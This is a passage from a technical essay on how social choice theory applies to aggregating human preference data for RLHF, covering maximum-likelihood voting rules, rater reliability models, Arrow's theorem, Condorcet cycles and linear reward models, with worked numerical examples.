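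The most likely ranking does not always start with the option most likely to be best. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) recounts Young's finding that when judgments are noisy enough, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best, even under Condorcet's assumption. This can happen in the table because B heads two fairly plausible rankings, with 5 and 6 disagreements, while A heads one with 4 and one with 9. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, B is more likely than A to be best when p is below about 59%, and A is more likely when p is higher. With 100 contributors split in the same proportions, the threshold falls to about 50.5%.

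### Which voting rules can be estimates of a truth

Conitzer and Sandholm took common voting rules and asked whether any noise model would make each one the maximum-likelihood estimator. The usual approach starts with a noise model and derives a rule from it. They required votes to be independent draws from the same distribution, given the correct outcome. Without independence the question is trivial, because a noise model can give zero probability to every set of votes on which the rule would be wrong.

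All *scoring rules*, which award points for each position in a ranking, pass the test. For the Borda count with three options, suppose voters put the truly best option first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. Each extra Borda point then doubles the likelihood. In the five-person example, A has 6 points, B has 7 and C has 2, so B is twice as likely as A to be the best option.

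Other voting rules fail as maximum-likelihood estimators because likelihoods multiply. If an outcome has the highest likelihood for each of two batches of votes, it must also have the highest likelihood for the combined votes. Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, can violate this condition. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, A wins in each of two groups of 13 voters. When the groups vote together, A has 8 first places and B and C have 9 each, so the rule eliminates A first. The rule therefore can't be a maximum-likelihood estimator of the winner, although it is one for the full ranking under some noise model.

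No model of independent, identically distributed rankings makes the Copeland rule's winner, or its ranking, always the most likely to be correct. Taking majority labels before fitting produces the Copeland order, so no such model supports a developer who thinks of that step as removing noise. Three other well-known rules, Bucklin, maximin and ranked pairs, fail in the same way.

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) points out that the consistency argument, combined with a theorem Young proved in 1975, leaves only scoring rules for choosing a winner, among rules that treat options symmetrically and respond continuously to the votes.

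Being a maximum-likelihood estimator under some noise model is weak support for a voting rule. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) notes that some rules meet this condition only under contrived noise models, and Conitzer and Sandholm question how reasonable their own constructions are. The case for using a rule on a particular dataset depends more on whether the noise model describes how that dataset's contributors make mistakes.

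### Combining partial lists from unequal sources

Kemeny's rule also applies when the sources are not people. In 2001, Cynthia Dwork, Ravi Kumar, Moni Naor and D. Sivakumar used it to study metasearch, which merges the results of several search engines into one list. A page may be missing from an engine's list because the engine ranked it too low or because it never found the page. One way to avoid guessing which is to count an engine's disagreements only on pairs of pages that both appear in its list.

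A list of 100 pages contains 4,950 pairs and a list of 10 contains 45, so simply counting disagreements gives the longer list 110 times as much influence. Dividing each list's disagreements by its number of pairs removes this advantage, but a designer might still want to give a better search engine more weight, and the votes alone do not determine the right weights.

Kemeny rankings are also hard to compute. Kawashima and Sukegawa (2026), in *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties*, note that the problem is NP-hard even with only four rankings to combine, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Twenty options can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways. Exact dynamic programming needs only about 20 × 2^20, or 21 million, steps, but that number more than doubles with each added option. Bradley–Terry scores are much easier to compute, which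 helps explain their appeal for large datasets.

Dwork and her colleagues proposed a compromise that needs less computation. It starts from any ranking and swaps neighbouring items whenever a majority of lists puts them in the opposite order. In the three-option example, B, A, C becomes A, B, C after one swap and needs no more. The method also resists search spam, because if most engines rank every page in one group above every page in another, the whole first group ends up higher, even if a spammer has manipulated one engine's ranking.

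### Estimating who is reliable

The methods above give every contributor the same accuracy. If a dataset records who made each judgment, an analyst can estimate accuracy along with the scores. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a reliability β for each contributor s to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(s chooses a over b) = σ(β_s × (u(a) − u(b)))

A contributor with β = 1 follows the ordinary model, one with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with β = −1 tends to choose the worse option. The algorithm estimates how closely each contributor's choices follow the current scores, uses those estimates to recalculate the scores, and repeats both steps until the scores settle. Crowd-BT, an earlier model from 2013, instead assumes that each contributor has their own probability of following the shared scores and otherwise follows the reversed scores.

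Shejole and colleagues tested their method on 250,249 judgments about which of two photographed people was older. It ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. On 11,763 judgments of reading difficulty, the figures were 69.6% and 68.0%, and Crowd-BT did slightly better at 70.0%. The gains were much larger when the researchers added artificial spammers to the age data, who clicked at random, always chose the same side of the screen, or reversed their answers. As spammers rose to 44% of the pool, the ordinary fit became substantially worse, while the models that estimate each contributor's reliability held up best.

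These are good tests of error correction, because people have real ages and the passages had standard reading levels. They don't show what happens when contributors disagree about what is desirable.

### A minority that looks like bad raters

The model estimates each contributor's reliability only from their agreement with the shared scores, which are themselves estimated from the same contributors' choices. Reversing the sign of every utility and every reliability leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether the majority is reliable and the minority reversed, or the other way round. Deciding between the two requires something more, such as questions with known answers or an assumption that most people are reliable.

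In the three-option example, suppose the analyst gives each group its own reliability parameter β and assumes that the larger group's β is positive. The likelihood then nears its maximum as the utilities approach a strict A, B, C ranking, with the 60% group almost perfectly reliable and the 40% group's β below zero. Yet the 40% group is just as consistent as the majority and agrees with it on how B and C rank.

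A negative reliability reverses the minority's influence. In the algorithm of Shejole and colleagues, a choice of B over A raises B's score in proportion to the contributor's reliability, so when the reliability is negative, a vote for B lowers B's score and pushes the result towards A.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) showed a similar problem with labels instead of comparisons. They simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, who labeled 500 items. On some items the groups had different true opinions, and individual raters sometimes answered at random. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting and four standard reliability models recovered the minority's opinions less accurately.

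Ivey and colleagues' model estimates a separate correct label for each group of raters. Its estimates of rater competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a standard model. The researchers conclude that the usual approach can make good raters look poor when disagreement is systematic. But their method requires knowing each rater's group, and small groups need many more labels. With 30% of raters in the minority, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy on the minority's opinions. With 10%, the method would need more than 15 labels per item.

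A rater can also get a low reliability score simply because they labeled too few examples for a stable estimate. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) found that this explained most of the very low scores in a preference dataset for language models. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found that even models that predict each rater's own answers generally work better for raters who tend to agree with others.

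### If there is no truth to estimate

Micha argues that when people legitimately differ in values or priorities, a method should be judged by whether it satisfies *axioms*, not by its accuracy. Axioms are general conditions that a fair or sensible method ought to meet. One example is unanimity, which requires that if every contributor prefers a to b, the result ranks a above b. Axioms don't depend on which option is truly better, so they apply even if there is no fact of the matter.

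The axiomatic approach treats every ballot as a real preference, even misclicks and random answers. Some attractive axioms also conflict, as Kenneth Arrow proved. And a dataset can contain both kinds of disagreement, since some people may be mistaken about facts while others hold different values.

Sometimes both views support the same rule. Kawashima and Sukegawa note that the Kemeny rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first and also satisfies a consistency condition, a rare combination. Someone who doubts that a correct ranking exists can therefore still defend A, B, C as a fair result. The two views differ over what the outcome means for the 40% who prefer B. If everyone was trying to identify the same correct answer, the majority has corrected the minority's mistake and the minority benefits, but if the groups want different things, the minority has lost and collecting more votes won't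 change that.

### What data could tell the two cases apart

Pooled comparisons alone can't show whether disagreement is error or a difference in values, because wavering individuals and firmly divided groups can produce the same shares. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for anonymous forced choices and add that an even split could also mean that nobody has a preference but the interface makes them choose anyway.

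Asking the same people again helps. Let D_different be the probability that two different people give different answers, and D_same the probability that one person does so when asked twice. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

D_different − D_same = τ/2

where τ measures persistent disagreement between people. In a 60–40 split between A and B, two randomly chosen people disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If individuals also contradict themselves 48% of the time, the whole split is momentary noise. If they never do, all of it is persistent. If they contradict themselves 16% of the time, two thirds of the disagreement is persistent. The calculation assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on remembering the first. To detect people with no preference, a survey also has to let them abstain or declare a tie.

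Another test is to compare each person's answers across pairs. In the three-option example, 40% of people are "wrong" about A against B, and 40% about A against C. If these were independent errors, 16% of people would make both and 48% would make exactly one. Instead, 40% make both and nobody makes just one. Independent noise cannot explain this pattern, although a shared misunderstanding about A could.

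Studies of repeated judgments have found both noise and stable differences between people. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions, each of which included the same six scenarios twice. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time would contradict themselves on 32% of repeated pairs. Two people chosen at random would disagree 50% of the time on a scenario that split the participants evenly, so some of their disagreement would still reflect stable differences.

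A change of answer isn't always an error. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants considered fewer factors as the study went on, while others changed more randomly. They argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or inattention. We can't reliably tell the two apart from choices alone.

People's preferences between chatbot responses can change within days. In a small retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found that ten people favoured the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons after three days. The rate was 59% when they had originally called one response only slightly better. To separate noise from persistent disagreement, an analyst would also have to measure how often different people agree on the same comparisons.

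Some answers may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that one person had rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In another dataset, 16.7% of ratings for prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. Less consistent raters also judged prompts to be less harmful, so the inconsistency did not average out. Removing these raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Unreliable answers can therefore affect the result, but the filtered verdict is not necessarily more correct, since people who see less harm might also differ in their values.

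Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the reasons for disagreement in two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these cases and attributed most of them to matters such as length, format or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of the sampled cases. This is good evidence against dismissing disagreement as carelessness, although the researchers inferred the reasons themselves and agreed only moderately with one another on how to classify them.

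Disagreement that follows group membership is harder to explain as random noise. But Ivey and colleagues report that demographic traits explain substantial variation in some datasets and little in others. Their group-based method improved predictions of politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness ratings. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that individual reactions to particular items may explain much of the variation in labels, and more of it than raters' characteristics do. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) identifies some polarization that no possible grouping of raters can account for. People within a group can also have stable differences, so the lack of a demographic pattern is weak evidence that a disagreement is error.

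People can disagree persistently without having different values. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate variation due to the item, the person and the occasion, and offer a test of whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or a different truth for each person. In one of their illustrations, two people consistently disagree about whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures because only one has the relevant medical knowledge. Repeating the question would make this look like a stable difference between people, even though one of them is wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. These raters could consistently give different answers without disagreeing about values, because they interpret the question differently.

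## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

Judging a method by axioms is harder when the axioms conflict. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a short list of modest-looking conditions cannot all hold at once. The Bradley–Terry fit violates one of them. Some writers on AI conclude from Arrow's result that no fair procedure can align a model with many people, while others conclude that designers must choose which condition to give up.

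### Arrow's conditions

Arrow considered rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and return one collective ranking, possibly with ties. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, state his conditions in roughly this form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives an answer for every possible profile.
- *Transitivity*: the collective ranking is complete, and if it puts a above b and b above c, it puts a above c.
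- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers a to b, the collective ranking puts a above b.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of a and b depends only on how each person ranks a against b.
- *No dictator*: there is no one person whose preference for a over b always prevails, whatever the others want.

With two options, majority voting meets all five. With three or more, no rule does.

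### Why the conditions conflict

In the three-option example, any ranking that respects unanimity must side with one group on some pair of options although everyone outside that group disagrees. The 60% group ranks A, B, C and the 40% group ranks B, C, A. Everyone prefers B to C, so B must rank above C. If A ranks above C, the 60% group prevails on that pair. If A does not rank above C, it must rank below B, and the 40% group prevails on A against B.

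Independence turns that one victory into control over every pair. Suppose the 60% group got A above C. Now let this group rank A, C, B, while the others put C first and A and B below it in any order. Nobody's preference between A and C has changed, so A stays above C. Everyone prefers C to B, so C ranks above B, and by transitivity A ranks above B. This holds however the others order A and B, so by independence the 60% group gets A above B whenever all its members prefer A to B. Similar steps give the group the same power over every other pair, and the same reasoning applies to the 40% group if it was the one that prevailed.

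The last step shrinks the controlling group by dividing it in two. Suppose one part ranks A > B > C, the other part ranks B > C > A, and everyone outside the group ranks C > A > B. The whole group prefers B to C, so the rule puts B above C. As before, it must then put either A above C, which only the first part wants, or B above A, which only the second part wants. In either case, a smaller group now controls everything. Repeating the division eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

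### What the pooled fit gives up

When all pairs are equally common, the fit ranks the three options B, A, C. This ranking matches the 40% group's preference between A and B and the 60% group's preference between A and C, which is impossible under a rule that satisfies unanimity, transitivity and independence. The scores are always transitive, and in this example they also respect the unanimous preference for B over C, so the fit must violate independence.

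Removing C from the dataset reverses the fitted ranking of A and B. With C included, the fitted gap was 0.31 in B's favour. Without C, the only remaining comparison is A against B, which A wins 60 to 40, so the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in A's favour. Nobody's preference between A and B changed, and C is nobody's first choice, since everyone prefers B to it.

Strictly, Arrow's condition concerns changes in people's rankings while the list of options stays fixed. The fit fails this version too. Suppose three quarters of the 40% group move C below A, so they now rank B, A, C. A's shares against its two opponents become 60% and 90%, which add up to 1.5, while B's still add up to 1.4. A moves into first place, even though the people who changed their rankings still prefer B to A. Results like this can give people a reason to misreport their preferences, which is the subject of the later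 Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

The dependence on C is reasonable if the options have true qualities and people judge them with Bradley–Terry noise. Comparisons with C are then evidence about A and B, just as results against shared opponents help to rate two football teams. The dependence is harder to defend if the groups want different things. The 40% group placed C between B and A, which might suggest that its members feel strongly about A, but this is a guess because a ranking doesn't record how strong preferences are.

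The name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" can also mislead, because economists use it both for Arrow's condition on how a rule combines people's preferences and for a property of how one person chooses. The Bradley–Terry model has the latter property, since the odds that a person picks a over b do not depend on what else is available. A method can assume this about each person and still violate Arrow's condition.

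### Ways around the theorem

Arrow requires a rule to handle every profile, but real preferences may be more orderly. In 1948 Duncan Black studied options that lie along a line, such as short, medium and long answers. Each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of people, pairwise majority voting on such *single-peaked* profiles always produces a transitive ranking and meets the rest of Arrow's conditions.

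The three-option example is single-peaked, with B in the middle, because nobody ranks B last. Its majorities give the ranking A, B, C. The proof above needed people to rank A, C, B, which puts the middle option last, so it doesn't work for single-peaked profiles. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't justify the fit's answer here, because a rule that meets the conditions exists for such profiles and returns a different ranking.

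Removing an option also leaves the fitted utility gaps between the others unchanged when some utility vector matches the pool's comparison shares exactly. Each pair's fitted gap then equals the log-odds of that pair's comparison share.

One can also relax the assumption that the rule uses only rankings. In the earlier example, where each group assigned comparable utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to the options in its order of preference, B's average of 9.4 beats A's 6 whether or not C is on the list. Ranking options by average utility also respects unanimity and has no dictator. (Harsanyi's theorem, discussed later, offers a separate argument for averaging.) But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if the rule uses only the distances on each person's own scale. Escaping it also requires comparing utilities between people, and pooled comparisons supply no common scale for this.

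### Does Arrow's theorem limit alignment?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training a model while treating all contributors equally. Arrow did not prove this. Many rules, including the Borda count, treat everyone equally, though each fails at least one of Arrow's conditions. The practical difficulty is that several defensible rules remain and give different results.

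Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count ranks the options C, B, A, and so would a Bradley–Terry fit with free scores and equally common pairs. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then A beats B by 12 votes to 11, giving A, B, C. The ranked pairs method starts from the majority preferences: A over B, B over C, and C over A. It discards the one with the narrowest margin, A over B, and returns B, C, A. Each option wins under one of the rules, so two developers could hire the same people, collect the same opinions, and train noticeably different models by using different rules. This is good support for Mishra's recommendation that developers disclose their voting rule, though the theorem does not establish the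 stronger claim.

Mishra also relies on a theorem Sen published in 1970. Sen proved that no rule can, for every profile of preferences, both let at least two people each decide a private matter and respect unanimous preferences. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides about his own reading, the rule must rank the libertine reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above the prude reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it.

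Mishra adapts this to three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. One contributor ranks "complicated" first, then "fascist", then "not fascist". The other ranks "not fascist" first, then "complicated", then "fascist". As printed, the example contains no conflict, because the second contributor's ranking respects both protected choices and the only unanimous preference, for "complicated" over "fascist".

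Sen's theorem is still correct, but it does not support Mishra's conclusion that any model trained with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". Both theorems show that each rule fails for some profile of preferences, not that it fails for all of them. If everyone agrees, for example, a rule that respects unanimity gives them all what they want. Mishra recommends building models for narrower groups, which probably does reduce disagreement, but Arrow's theorem applies to small groups as well as large ones.

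Conitzer and colleagues argue that, given the theorem, avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoes means weakening independence. They say designers should then ask which other conditions matter for AI. For example, elections should satisfy anonymity, which means the result doesn't change if two voters swap ballots. An AI developer might reasonably reject that condition and give experienced evaluators more weight.

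Dai and Fleisig also reject the inference that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input unworkable. They think many conditions need restating first, because RLHF produces scores instead of a winner. In their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population prefers a to b by more than some margin, a's score must exceed b's by more than that margin.

But restating a condition can change what it requires. Dai and Fleisig's version of the Condorcet condition uses the population's average strength of preference, which they describe as capturing majority preference. With the utilities of 10, 9 and 0 above, the original condition selects A because 60% of people prefer it to B. Their version would favour B, since the average strength of preference is in B's favour.

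The failure of independence is also more troubling in RLHF than in elections, because public rules determine who can stand for office, while incidental engineering choices largely determine which irrelevant alternatives end up in a preference dataset.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Majority preferences can be inconsistent with one another, although they are consistent in the three-option example. Suppose three equal groups rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, and it arises even though each person's preferences are consistent.

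The log-odds around such a loop add up to 3 log 2 instead of zero, and the best fit is a three-way tie, with a loss of 0.693 per comparison. A model that could predict two thirds for each pair would have a loss of 0.637. The difference of 0.057 is the extra loss from requiring a single vector.

Whichever response a developer chooses, there is another that two thirds of people would prefer, even though the tied scores suggest that people are indifferent. Because the scores are equal, the last stage of RLHF also leaves the probabilities of the three responses unchanged.

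No formula for the scores can match majority preferences that form a cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that the response preferred by a majority get the higher score, by any margin. They prove that if no pair is exactly tied, such scores exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also prove that any longer cycle implies a cycle among three responses, so an analyst only has to check triples.

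A cycle does not always affect the winner. In one example, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, making it the Condorcet winner. A Bradley–Terry fit also ranks it first when all pairs are equally common. The cycle only makes the order of the other three unreliable.

### Splitting the data into a ranking and a cycle

Most datasets are partly consistent and partly cyclic. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed a method, now known as HodgeRank, for measuring each part. They compare the problem to currency exchange, where rates come from a single list of prices only if converting money around any loop of currencies returns the amount you started with. Pairwise preferences must pass the same test to come from a single list of scores.

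The method starts with a number for each pair, such as the majority margin, which is the share preferring the first option minus the share preferring the second. It then uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to these numbers. The cyclic remainder is what is left after subtracting the score differences from the original numbers. With three options and equally common pairs, each pair's remainder is a third of the sum of the margins around the loop. In the original 60–40 example, the margins add up to 1.

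| Pair | Margin | Explained by scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| C over A | −0.20 | −0.53 | 0.33 |

The scores are 0.27 for B, 0.13 for A and −0.40 for C. This is the Borda order again, and Jiang and colleagues present their method as a generalisation of the Borda count to incomplete data. Measured by squared size, the remainder makes up 31% of the total, compared with 100% for the cycle with three equal groups. This example has no Condorcet cycle, so the majorities agree on a ranking, but their sizes don't fit any set of scores, and the mismatch is large enough to reverse A and B.

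Using log-odds instead of margins brings the method closer to the Bradley–Terry model. The scores still differ somewhat from a maximum-likelihood fit, because least squares penalises errors differently and a unanimous pair has infinite log-odds.

With more options, it also matters which of them the remainder involves. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets whose collective preferences form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A ranking of these foods would reliably place the second group above the first, but the order within each group would be meaningless. When some pairs have no comparisons, the data can also be consistent on every triple and still contain a longer cycle. The method measures these longer cycles separately from inconsistency within triples.

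Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the remainder alongside any ranking as a "certificate of reliability". It can be computed quickly, unlike a Kemeny ranking. But a large remainder does not show why the data are inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues point out that cycles can be a real feature of a group's preferences, and that even one person can produce them by judging on several criteria.

### How common are cycles?

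Three options can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues drew the proportions of people holding each ranking at random and found that about 6% of the resulting populations had cyclic majorities. They also prove that as the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of labelers can stay at three, although Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of labelers.

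The simplest version of the theorem assumes that every ranking is equally likely, which social choice theorists call *impartial culture*. Cycles then become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Three labelers can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the chance is 1 in 18. We can divide 300 responses into 100 separate triples, which are independent under impartial culture. The chance that none of these triples has a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. The chance that the whole set has no cycle is even smaller, because the set contains many other triples.

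Impartial culture is unrealistic because some responses are more popular than others. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to the *Luce model*, in which each response has a positive weight. Each person ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each one from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. Cycles again become almost certain, as long as the weights stay within fixed bounds.

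The Luce model implies that a person ranks a above b with probability λ(a)/(λ(a) + λ(b)), where λ(a) is the weight of response a. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with utility log λ. In an unlimited population of such people, a utility vector would fit the comparison shares perfectly, with no cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from using a small panel. For a fixed list of responses with unequal weights, they disappear as the panel grows.

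The theorem is therefore weak evidence that people's values are cyclic, and Liu and colleagues go too far when they conclude from it that RLHF cannot represent human preferences effectively. The theorem concerns whether at least one cycle exists among what may be millions of triples. Under impartial culture with three labelers, 1 triple in 18 is cyclic on average, however many responses there are. Cycles do occur in large electorates, and in 2001 Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported one in Danish voters' preferences for prime minister. An analyst has to measure the cycles in a particular dataset to judge whether they matter there.

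### How features hide or reveal cycles

A cycle in the data may disappear when a reward model treats responses with the same features as identical. Dong and colleagues divide the avoidable loss into the *embedding loss*, which comes from merging these responses, and the *agreement cost*, which comes from fitting a single utility to the merged data.

Their three-response example has the same shares as the Condorcet cycle above. Suppose the model's only feature has the same value for the first and third responses. The second response then wins half its comparisons with that merged pair, so the merged data look like a tie, which a utility vector fits perfectly. The agreement cost is zero, and the embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison between different responses. If a second feature separates all three responses, the embedding loss falls to zero and the agreement cost rises to 0.057. The total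 is unchanged, but it can now be traced to the cycle.

Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the agreement cost never falls as features are added, but not that the cost itself always rises. They also show that training the features and scores together does not reliably find the best balance.

Dong and colleagues used three real datasets, which contain ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi) and human judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). They described each item with a pretrained text encoder and fitted one score to each group of items that the features could not distinguish. Both parts of the loss changed as the theory suggests. In the tests of direct preference optimization, they kept the trained model fixed and averaged its implied scores within each group, so those tests don't show how well a model retrained with more features would do.

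### When the fit respects majorities

Even without a cycle, the fit can overrule a majority, as it does when it puts B above A. Xiao and colleagues reply that this rarely happens in practice. Their reply depends on exactly one labeler judging each pair of responses, though different labelers may judge different pairs and the verdicts may form cycles. Under that condition, Xiao and colleagues prove that the fit puts any Condorcet winner first and that, if all the verdicts form a ranking, it returns that ranking.

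If the verdicts on n responses form a ranking, the top response wins n − 1 comparisons, the next wins n − 2, and so on. Ordering the responses by number of wins therefore gives the same ranking.

The three-option example violates the assumption because many people judge each pair. B's unanimous victory over C therefore counts for more than A's 60% victory. With only one verdict per pair, every victory would count the same.

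The fit can also respect majorities when many people judge each pair. It does so if, whenever a majority prefers a to b, a does at least as well as b against every other option. Statisticians call this condition *strong stochastic transitivity*, and it ensures that a has the higher Borda score, whichever opponents are most common. It holds if the shares match a Bradley–Terry model, or if they are all 0 or 1 and contain no cycle. It fails in the three-option example because A beats B but wins only 60% of the time against C, whereas B wins all of its comparisons with C.

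The guarantee about Condorcet winners is also less useful when there are many responses. Liu and colleagues prove that, under impartial culture and the bounded Luce model, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of responses n grows. With three labelers, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so most large sets of responses would have no Condorcet winner.

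Xiao and colleagues call the fit's respect for majorities "largely incidental", because developers use one labeler per comparison to save money. If a developer asked several people about each pair, the shares would describe the population better, but the guarantee would no longer apply unless the developer first reduced each pair's answers to a majority label.

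## Does the fit respect unanimous agreement and ignore duplicates?

The Bradley–Terry fit violates Arrow's independence condition, but it respects unanimity when each option has its own free score. Suppose every contributor ranks a above b. Anyone who prefers b to a third option z must also prefer a to z, so a wins at least as large a share of its comparisons with z as b does. Option a also wins every direct comparison with b. If both options face the same mix of opponents, a has the higher Borda score, so the fit, which ranks options by Borda score, places a above b.

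This guarantee can fail when the scores must come from shared feature weights, as they do in a reward model. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that perfect agreement is rare in practice. They think the failure still matters, because a method that contradicts a unanimous preference ignores the strongest possible evidence of consensus and does worse than every standard voting rule. Agreement is also more likely when the preferences come from a few written principles instead of many people. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. If unanimity fails in that setting, the reward model gives a higher score to a response that is worse by every principle.

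### Sharing weights between options

To study this problem, Micha and six co-authors introduced *linear social choice*, a model in which each option's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features. Each contributor ranks the options using their own weights, which the analyst doesn't know, and the analyst fits one set of weights to everyone's rankings. The features can therefore express any one contributor's ranking, and using a single contributor's weights for the whole group would respect every unanimous preference.

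Micha and co-authors prove that weights fitted to the pooled rankings can reverse a unanimous preference. The theorem covers the logistic loss and most other convex losses, including the hinge loss. It assumes complete rankings from everyone, so more data would not prevent this.

Their proof uses two groups and six options in three close pairs. In the version below, 60% of contributors have weights (1, 3), the other 40% have weights (−1, 0), and all pairs are equally common.

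| Option | Features | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| P′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| Q′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

The fitted weights are about 0.22 and 0.09. Everyone prefers R′ to R, but the fit puts R first. (The published proof contains an incorrect set of weights. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that correcting it leaves the theorem intact.)

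The fit also fails *pairwise majority consistency*. Under this condition, if the majority preferences form a ranking that some set of weights produces, the fit must return that ranking. Here the majority ranking is the 60% group's, which the weights (1, 3) produce, but the fit swaps R and R′.

The reversed gap is small, and with β = 10 in the last stage of RLHF it multiplies the odds in favour of R by only about 1.2. But the contributors may care a lot about the difference between R and R′, since a small difference in features can correspond to an important difference in content.

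### Why a unanimous preference can lose

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure using an example with only one contributor and three options. X has features (1, 0), Y has (0, 0) and Z has (−0.1, 0.1). If the contributor's weights are 0.5 and 1, the utilities are 0.5 for X, 0.05 for Z and 0 for Y, so the contributor ranks them X, Z, Y.

If we limit the size of the fitted weights by requiring their squares to add up to 1, the weights with the lowest loss are about 0.998 and 0.055. These give Z a utility of −0.094, which puts it below Y and reverses a preference of the only person in the data. The table compares the loss from these weights with that from the contributor's own weights, shrunk to the permitted size.

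| Pair | Loss with the contributor's weights | Loss with the best permitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| X over Z | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Z over Y | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Total | 1.68 | 1.34 |

X is far from the other two options, so a large first weight makes the fit's predictions much more confident for two of the three pairs. Y and Z are so close together that no permitted weights could separate their utilities by more than 0.14, so ranking them correctly reduces the loss only slightly. Without the limit on the weights there would be no conflict, because multiplying the contributor's weights by 100 gives utilities of 50, 5 and 0 and brings the total loss below 0.01.

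Analysts don't usually impose such a limit, but disagreement creates one. If some contributors prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, the loss contains both log(1 + e^(−d)) and log(1 + e^d), where d is the fitted gap between the options. Widening the gap lowers one term but raises the other without bound, so large gaps on disputed pairs produce a large loss. Since every gap comes from the same weights, the weights have to stay small too, provided that the disputed pairs differ in enough ways to restrict the weight on every feature.

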